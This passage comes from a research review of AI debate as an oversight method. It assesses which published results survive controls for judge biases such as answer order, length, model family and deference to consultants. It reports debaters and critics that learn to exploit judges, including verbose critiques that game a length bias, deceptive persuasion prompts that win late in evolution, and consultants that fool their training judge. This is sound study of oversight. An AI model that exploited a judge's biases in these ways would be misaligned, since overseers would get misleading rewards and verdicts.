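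The trained debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words than those of its initial version. The trained consultant quoted 70% fewer words than its initial version, though this change was barely significant, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech had already appeared in its first. Quoting more should help a judge that cannot see the story, but quotations can also pad a speech.

In one transcript, trained debaters made both useful and poor arguments about whether a man wanted to ask his girlfriend to live with him for a while or to marry him forever. They quoted the proposals he had rehearsed, which bear directly on the question. But the debater arguing for marriage also quoted a long passage in which he kicks a broken lift door, as evidence of his commitment. The opponent claimed that one of this debater's genuine quotations was missing from the text, then quoted the same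 line. A judge that rewards quotations without reading them closely would encourage both kinds of argument.

The other judge was GPT-4o without fine-tuning. Across versions of the debater, win rates under this judge and the training judge had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for consultants. The consultants seem to have learned tricks that worked mainly on the training judge, while the debaters learned something that also persuaded GPT-4o. However, both judges are OpenAI models and could share a bias toward speeches with many quotations. The correlation is also between win rates, so it does not show that GPT-4o became more accurate.

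### Exploitation during later training

Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, tracked debating style more closely by evolving debate prompts instead of training weights. They began with five prompts in each of seven families, including rationality, authority, emotional appeal and deception. In each of 20 generations, the prompts competed before a model judge, they dropped the lower-rated half of each family, and a language model wrote variations on the remaining prompts.

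In an example run with a 7-billion-parameter model and 100 questions, rational strategies were the most persuasive until the last two generations, when deceptive ones overtook them. Each family of strategies evolved separately, so deception did not spread through the whole population. An experimenter should expect this late shift if selection eventually favors strategies that exploit weaknesses in the judge.

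In another run, with only 10 questions, the ratings of individual prompts correlated at 0.892 with judge accuracy. Reedi and colleagues take this as evidence that persuasion leads to truth. But one of the seven families consisted of deliberately inept strategies, which the procedure kept inept by discarding the best ones. Including them widens the range of skill, which can produce a high correlation even if accuracy hardly rises among competent strategies. The correlation does not show whether the late rise in deception would harm the judge's accuracy.

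In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) report the clearest case of a bias growing during training. They used reinforcement learning to train a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The model acted both as a generator, which solved a competition-style mathematics problem, and as a critic, which argued that the solution was wrong. The generator's reward was the share of the judge's eight verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

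In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic's outputs grew much longer, and the critic soon won on almost every problem, which the researchers attribute to the judge's verbosity bias. A judge that rejects nearly every solution gives the generator almost nothing to learn from. The problem might be milder in a debate between assigned answers, where both sides can respond to the same incentive. Here the critic always attacks the solution, so any advantage it gains pushes every verdict toward rejection.

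Limits of 50 to 150 words on critiques, with a penalty for exceeding them, prevented this. The judge's agreement with the correct answers then stayed stable for much longer than when the generator trained alone and the judge increasingly accepted wrong solutions. Peak accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when an answer checker supplied the reward, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the last two. However, the word limits also stopped the critic from explaining complicated errors.

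The generator may have taken longer to exploit the judge in the debate runs partly because it trained more slowly. Those runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the generator's solutions. Slower training does not explain the higher peak, which is a smaller effect but easier to credit to the critic.

Kenton and colleagues think that debate training probably teaches the players to exploit the judge unless the experimenters restrict them. They cite concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, whose generator also became more accurate while its critic learned to win with spurious objections. They suggest that the results differed partly because Wells and colleagues used easier problems, which left the critic little to learn about finding real errors.

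These experiments show that training can teach debaters to exploit a judge's length bias and that a word limit can restrict this. They don't show how length and tone change on the true and false sides when debaters argue for assigned answers, as in most debate experiments. Researchers could use Arnesen and colleagues' set-up to find out by recording the length and tone of each side's arguments throughout training, then measuring accuracy with a judge that comes from another company and supplied none of the rewards.

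## Which published debate results hold up

Evidence for debate is strongest when a study reports the same comparison before and after controlling for bias. Few papers do this, and those that do usually test one bias at a time. Human judges provide another check because they have no model family to favour, although they have their own biases.

### Hidden stories with model and human judges

The best-known result in favour of debate comes from Khan and colleagues. When judges answered questions about a story they could not see, both models and people were more accurate with debate than with consultancy or no help.

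| Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Debate's lead over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 48% | 54% | 76% | 22 points |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | 10 points |

The experiments controlled for position by swapping the order, for length by setting equal word limits, and for any advantage from a debater's model family by having the same model argue both sides. Human judges saw the answers in random positions. Debate beat consultancy both when these judges read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and when they could question the speakers (p = 0.048). It also did so in every earlier trial that included both protocols. The direction of the result therefore does not depend on using model judges.

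The model scores in the table come from only 47 questions, but the researchers repeated the comparison on 400. They gave several model judges the same transcripts, and debate beat consultancy with each one. The judges in the paper included Claude 2.1 and Mixtral 8x7B, which come from different companies than GPT-4-Turbo, so debate's lead does not depend on a judge favouring its own model family's writing.

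The size of debate's lead over consultancy is less certain with model judges. People scored 12 points higher than the models both without help and with debate, but 24 points higher with consultancy. The models' poor results in consultancy therefore account for the whole difference between the 22-point lead with model judges and the 10-point lead with people.

Part of this difference arises because the same gain in log-odds adds fewer percentage points near 100%. Debate raised log-odds over consultancy by 0.73 for people and 0.99 for the models. If the models had gained only 0.73 and their debate score had stayed the same, they would have scored about 60% with consultancy, and debate's lead would have been about 16 points. This explains nearly half of the 12-point difference, leaving 6 or 7 points unexplained.

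Deference to the consultant plausibly explains the rest. If GPT-4-Turbo agreed with consultants 90% of the time and was right 54% of the time, it agreed with about 94% of the consultants who argued for the correct answer and 86% of those who argued for a wrong one. A majority vote over several of its verdicts raised accuracy in debate but lowered it by up to half a point in consultancy. Voting should have removed some of its mistakes in consultancy if they had been mostly random.

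Other explanations are possible. GPT-4-Turbo may have found the consultants' arguments more convincing than people did because it had written and selected them. The human judges had practised, and the researchers kept only 21 of the 30 they recruited. With 47 questions, a difference of 6 or 7 points could also be due to chance. The data are not enough to separate these causes, so the 22-point lead is a poor estimate of how much debate would help a judge that didn't defer to consultants.

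Comparing debate with answering without help avoids this problem because it does not involve a consultant. In this comparison, debate improved accuracy by 28 points for both models and people. The human figure is less exact because people answered without help on a separate set of 24 questions. The researchers used the same criteria to choose both sets, but one may have been a few points harder.

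Both results apply to tasks in which the debaters can quote a text that the judge cannot see. Khan and colleagues also tested debate without hidden information on ten benchmarks, with GPT-4 as both debater and judge. On every benchmark except TruthfulQA, debate did worse than the best method of prompting a single model. They also had Claude 2 judge debates between GPT-4 models on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and Claude 2 did no better than when it answered alone.

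When judges can't see the text and quotations are verified, debate still beats both consultancy and no help after controlling for order and length. Debate's 22-point lead over consultancy with model judges is weaker evidence of its benefit, because much of that lead may come from how readily the judges accepted consultants' arguments.

### Nine tasks and four model judges

Kenton and colleagues tested whether the result extended beyond stories, using nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. Five tasks covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science with no hidden text, and one combined text with images. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the debater and consultant, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models.

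Debate beat consultancy when the consultant argued for the correct answer half the time. The evidence is weakest for the image task. The main text says consultancy was significantly worse on that task, but an appendix lists it as an exception to the clear difference between the protocols.

Debate did not consistently beat the judge answering alone, as the next table shows. The judge did best when it could read the article itself.

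| Judge | Relation to the debaters | Debate against no help, hidden article | Debate against no help, no hidden text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Same company | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Different company | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Same family | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Same model | Better | Worse |

GPT-3.5 was the only judge from another company, and the only one that clearly improved with debate on tasks without a hidden text. A preference for its own family's writing cannot explain the improvement. But a p-value of 0.037 is weak evidence when there are four judges, and two of the others did worse with debate.

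Kenton and colleagues reported their results with and without a control for answer order. Without the control, they put the correct answer first or second at random. With it, they ran each question in both orders and generated a new debate each time. Average accuracy did not change significantly, so they concluded that random placement is enough.

The conclusion Kenton and colleagues reached seems to conflict with the advice from Khan and colleagues to judge both orders, but the two groups started from different set-ups. In a footnote citing private communication, Kenton and colleagues say that the single-order runs by Khan and colleagues always put the correct answer first. This gave an unfair advantage to a judge that favoured the first answer. Swapping the order would have removed that advantage, but random placement already removes it on average.

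The test does not show that position bias was harmless, because neither method restores the accuracy that a biased judge loses. The judges often favoured one position, and did so more in debate than in the other protocols, so the bias may have reduced debate's measured lead.

Length could have favored debate over consultancy. Kenton and colleagues asked debaters and consultants for no more than 150 words per turn, so over three rounds the judge could read 900 words of argument in a debate but only 450 in a consultancy. However, reducing both protocols to one round made no significant difference. A one-round debate contains at most 300 words, fewer than a three-round consultancy, so the extra text probably does not explain debate's lead.

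A judge can also fail to benefit from debate because it makes logical errors, not only because it is biased. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about logic puzzles that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged incorrectly. In 11 of them, the judge made a logical error, although the losing debater often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument. Swapping the order of the arguments or shortening them would not help a judge that cannot follow a correct objection.

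The study only modestly supports the claim that more persuasive debaters make judges more accurate. Judge accuracy rose slightly with the debaters' ratings, mainly on tasks with a hidden article, and choosing the best of four arguments raised a debater's rating without significantly raising accuracy. Self-preference may also have skewed the ratings. Judges from the Gemini family rated GPT-3.5 lower as a debater than its general ability would suggest, and the researchers suspected self-preference but did not report ratings from a judge outside the family.

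Debate therefore still outperforms a randomly assigned consultant when order is controlled for and when the judge comes from another company. There is only weak evidence that debate improves on the judge's own answer when no text is hidden from the judge.

### When the lone speaker chooses its answer

Both studies assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares consultancy to a common situation in which a person has to decide whether to accept one model's answer. In that situation, however, the model normally argues for the answer it considers correct, not an assigned one.

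Kenton and colleagues tested open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it chose, by keeping only the consultancies where the assigned answer matched the model's own choice. The judge was equally likely to believe the consultant whether that choice was right or wrong. The researchers also analysed debates this way, following the debater whose assigned answer matched the model's own choice. Judges rejected that debater's wrong answers much more often than the consultant's, but they also rejected more of its correct answers.

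Debate no longer had higher overall accuracy than open consultancy, which did better on tasks with a hidden article and about equally well on the others. This is because a judge who usually accepts the consultant's answer is more accurate when the consultant is right more often. Suppose a judge accepts the consultant's answer 90% of the time, whether or not it is correct, and is right in 78% of debates. If the consultant is right half the time, the judge scores 50% with consultancy, 28 points below debate. If the consultant is right 90% of the time, the judge scores 82%, 4 points above debate.

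Whether debate beats consultancy depends on how often the consultant is wrong. A judge with high overall accuracy can still be a poor source of training rewards if it accepts nearly every mistake. Kenton and colleagues argue that debate is less likely to reinforce a model's errors, and their results support this more clearly than they support a general gain in accuracy.

A later experiment by Carro and colleagues also shows how a lone speaker can sway a judge. They prompted Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either a correct or a mistaken general belief about a scientific topic, then asked it about a specific claim before and after showing it the arguments.

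| Judge's initial belief | Protocol | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Consultancy | 92% | 75% |
| Correct | Debate | 91.4% | 93.4% |
| Mistaken | Consultancy | 11% | 21% |
| Mistaken | Debate | 13.1% | 8.1% |

The consultant talked some judges out of correct beliefs and others out of mistaken ones. In debate, judges moved slightly further towards the belief in their prompt. These changes nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy stayed close to 50% with either protocol. Average accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that a consultant can change a judge's mind in situations where a debate cannot.

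This is hard to interpret as ordinary persuasion because the prompt instructed the judge to answer from the assigned point of view but to change its mind if the arguments were strong enough. Carro and colleagues suggest the judge may have been balancing these two instructions rather than revising a belief.

### Critics of code and logic puzzles

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal avoided forcing speakers to defend wrong answers. A proposer writes a solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle and argues for it. In a debate, a critic built on the same model decides whether it agrees with the solution and explains why. A weaker judge then marks the solution as correct or incorrect. In consultancy, the judge sees the same solution but hears only from the proposer.

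They did not use accuracy as their main measure because consultancy tends to make judges agree with the proposer. If most solutions are correct, a judge that accepts all of them will look accurate. They used macro-F1, which measures how well the judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions separately. For each type of solution, the F1 score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

In the F1 score for incorrect solutions, $TP$ is the number of incorrect solutions the judge marks as incorrect, $FP$ is the number of correct solutions it marks as incorrect, and $FN$ is the number of incorrect solutions it accepts. The formula for correct solutions swaps "correct" and "incorrect" in these definitions. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores.

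If 75 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge that accepts everything has an accuracy of 75% but a macro-F1 of only 0.43, because its F1 score for incorrect solutions is zero. A judge that accepts 60 of the correct solutions and rejects 15 of the 25 incorrect ones also has an accuracy of 75%, but its macro-F1 is 0.69.

Debate improved macro-F1 on three of the five pairs of models. The programming test had 976 problems and the puzzle test, ARC-AGI-2, had 120.

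| Debater and judge | Task | Debate's lead in macro-F1 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 points | below 0.001 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | below 0.001 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 0.003 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 points | 0.23 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points | 0.93 |

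In the three pairs that benefited from debate, judges accepted incorrect solutions at a rate 7 to 10 percentage points lower than with consultancy, and rejected correct solutions about as often. The critics in these pairs were better than the judges at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the other two pairs, the critics were no better than the judges at this, and the judges often repeated the critic's view without checking it. For example, when gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict, it had checked the solution itself 82% of the time in consultancy but only 31% in debate.

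The researchers then changed the judge or its instructions for the first pair in the table, while keeping the transcripts the same. This test therefore shows directly how much the result depends on the judge.

| Judge | Instructions | Consultancy macro-F1 | Debate macro-F1 | Debate's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 69.2 | 83.3 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 77.4 | 84.7 | 7.3 |
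| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 80.5 | 83.7 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 82.0 | 83.9 | 1.9 |

The published leads differ slightly from the gaps between the columns because of rounding. Scores with debate barely changed, while scores with consultancy rose by as much as 12.8 points. The last lead is not statistically significant (p = 0.12), so most of the original advantage came from one judge's weaknesses in handling consultancy.

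Part of the weakness came from the original instructions, which were meant to prevent bias. They told the judge to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to work through an example before deciding, and the smaller Qwen judge sometimes invented counterexamples that contained arithmetic errors. Removing these instructions raised its consultancy score by 8 points. But with gpt-oss-20B, the simpler instructions lowered the scores, partly because the judge more often failed to give its verdict in the required format. A warning against believing the speaker can therefore change debate's measured advantage, and the effect of the warning depends on the judge.

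Elasky and colleagues consider 7.3 points the more reliable estimate for the first pair. They did not repeat the two puzzle comparisons with the simpler instructions. The leads in those comparisons are also imprecise, with 95% intervals of about 6 to 23 points for Gemini and 6 to 26 for Claude, so they could shrink considerably if the judge or prompt changed.

Further tests make it unlikely that transcript length explains debate's advantage. Adding a second consultant, which doubled the amount of consultancy, did not significantly help the first pair and lowered the score of the pair judged by Qwen3-4B. Removing all rebuttals left debate's advantage almost unchanged, because the critic's first message supplied most of the benefit. Neither test measured whether the judge would favour the longer of two conflicting arguments.

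A larger gap in the evidence is that the judge belongs to the same model family as the proposer and critic in all five pairs. Self-preference could therefore have made judges accept too many solutions in consultancy, inflating debate's lead. Claude Opus 4.5 does not fully fit that explanation, because it rejected too many correct solutions when it saw no arguments. After it read the critic's first message, it accepted 33 percentage points more of the correct solutions and 8.5 points more of the incorrect ones.

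The programming result holds in a weaker form. Debate helps the smaller Qwen judge, but by about half as much as measured with the original prompt, and it helps little or not at all when the judge is as strong as the debaters. No one has tested the puzzle results with other prompts or repeated any of the results with a judge from another model family.

### Contested facts and mixed replications

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, by Rahman and colleagues, tested debate on subjects where judges often have strong opinions. They recruited people with either mainstream or sceptical views about Covid and asked them to judge factual claims before and after a debate or consultancy. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

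Final scores were 10 points higher with debate than with consultancy (p < 0.01), but people in the debate condition started almost 2 points ahead, so they improved by about 8 points more. Each person judged several claims, an average of 8.8 with debate and 6.6 with consultancy, so what they learned from one session could have influenced the next. Even so, these results support debate without relying on a model's judgement.

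The results from the study's model judges are harder to use as evidence. Some of these judges received a persona, a description of a person whose background and beliefs they should adopt. According to Carro and colleagues, judges with personas were more accurate than both people and models without personas. But a persona does not control for position, length or model family, and GPT-4o was sensitive to which debater spoke first. Models may also have learned many facts about Covid during training, so a high score after a debate does not show that the debate helped.

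Carro and colleagues tested both people and models on scientific claims unfamiliar to most people. They showed each person only one transcript, so earlier sessions couldn't affect later ones. People's accuracy rose 16 points to 57.6% after debate and fell 2.5 points to 48.8% after consultancy.

The difference between the protocols is uncertain. The percentages are based on 92 people in the debate condition and 80 in consultancy, so the final gap of 9 points has a 95% interval of roughly −6 to 24 points. The debate group also started at 41.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its improvement may have been a return towards the average.

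With human judges, debate's lead in final accuracy was about 10 points in all three studies, even though their tasks and procedures differed. The similarity may be partly luck, particularly because the newest estimate is so imprecise. With model judges, the lead ranged from 22 points in the study by Khan and colleagues to 2 points with Claude Sonnet 4 in the later study.

For the Claude comparison, Carro and colleagues used no belief prompt, showed the debates in both orders and asked debaters for at most 100 words per turn. Claude's accuracy fell from 84.4% to 78.9% with debate and to 76.6% with consultancy. Its accuracy was high to begin with, probably because it had seen many of the relevant facts in training, so wrong arguments could lower it more than correct ones could raise it. In the story experiments, the judges started near 50%.

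Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the arguments for both protocols, so the judge was again from the same family. Carro and colleagues tested consultancy only with this model judge. For the other judges, their results show only whether debate improved on the initial answer. Without belief prompts, GPT-5.2 improved significantly, while Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o showed no clear change. Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, about the level of guessing. All of these debates were judged in both orders, so a preference for one position is unlikely to explain why some judges gained and others lost.

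Debate showed no advantage over consultancy with Claude Sonnet 4, which counts against a general claim that it gives model judges better answers. The judge could often answer correctly without help, so this finding does not contradict the earlier results on hidden stories.

### The studies and their controls

The table lists which controls apply to each result. It has no column for tone because none of the controls described above makes the two sides sound equally confident. It includes the training result from Arnesen and colleagues, whose debaters and judge were models from different companies.

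| Study and claim | Order | Length | Judge's family | Human check | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues: debate beats consultancy with a hidden story | Both orders for models, random for people | Same maximum for both protocols | Judges from several companies | 10-point lead | Direction holds; 22-point lead with models weakened |
| Khan and colleagues: debate beats no help with a hidden story | Both orders for models, random for people | Limit on each argument | Judges from several companies | 28-point gain | Holds |
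| Kenton and colleagues: debate beats consultancy | Random, then both orders | Same limit per turn; number of rounds varied | One of four judges from another company | None | Holds when the consultant's answer is random |
| Kenton and colleagues: debate beats no help without a hidden text | Random, then both orders | Limit on each turn | Only the judge from another company clearly gained | None | Weak evidence |
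| Elasky and colleagues: a critic improves verdicts on code and puzzles | Not varied in the main tests | Extra consultant added; rebuttals removed | Same family in every pair | None | Weakened on code; family untested |
| Rahman and colleagues: debate beats consultancy on Covid claims | GPT-4o sensitive to the first speaker | Unclear | Does not apply to people | 10-point lead | Holds with people; weakened with model judges |
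| Carro and colleagues: debate does not beat consultancy with Claude Sonnet 4 | Both orders | 100 words per turn in debate | Same family | 9-point lead, uncertain | Holds for this judge; other families untested |
| Arnesen and colleagues: training debaters to win raises accuracy | Random | Probably capped | Different companies | None | Holds for order and family; tone untested |
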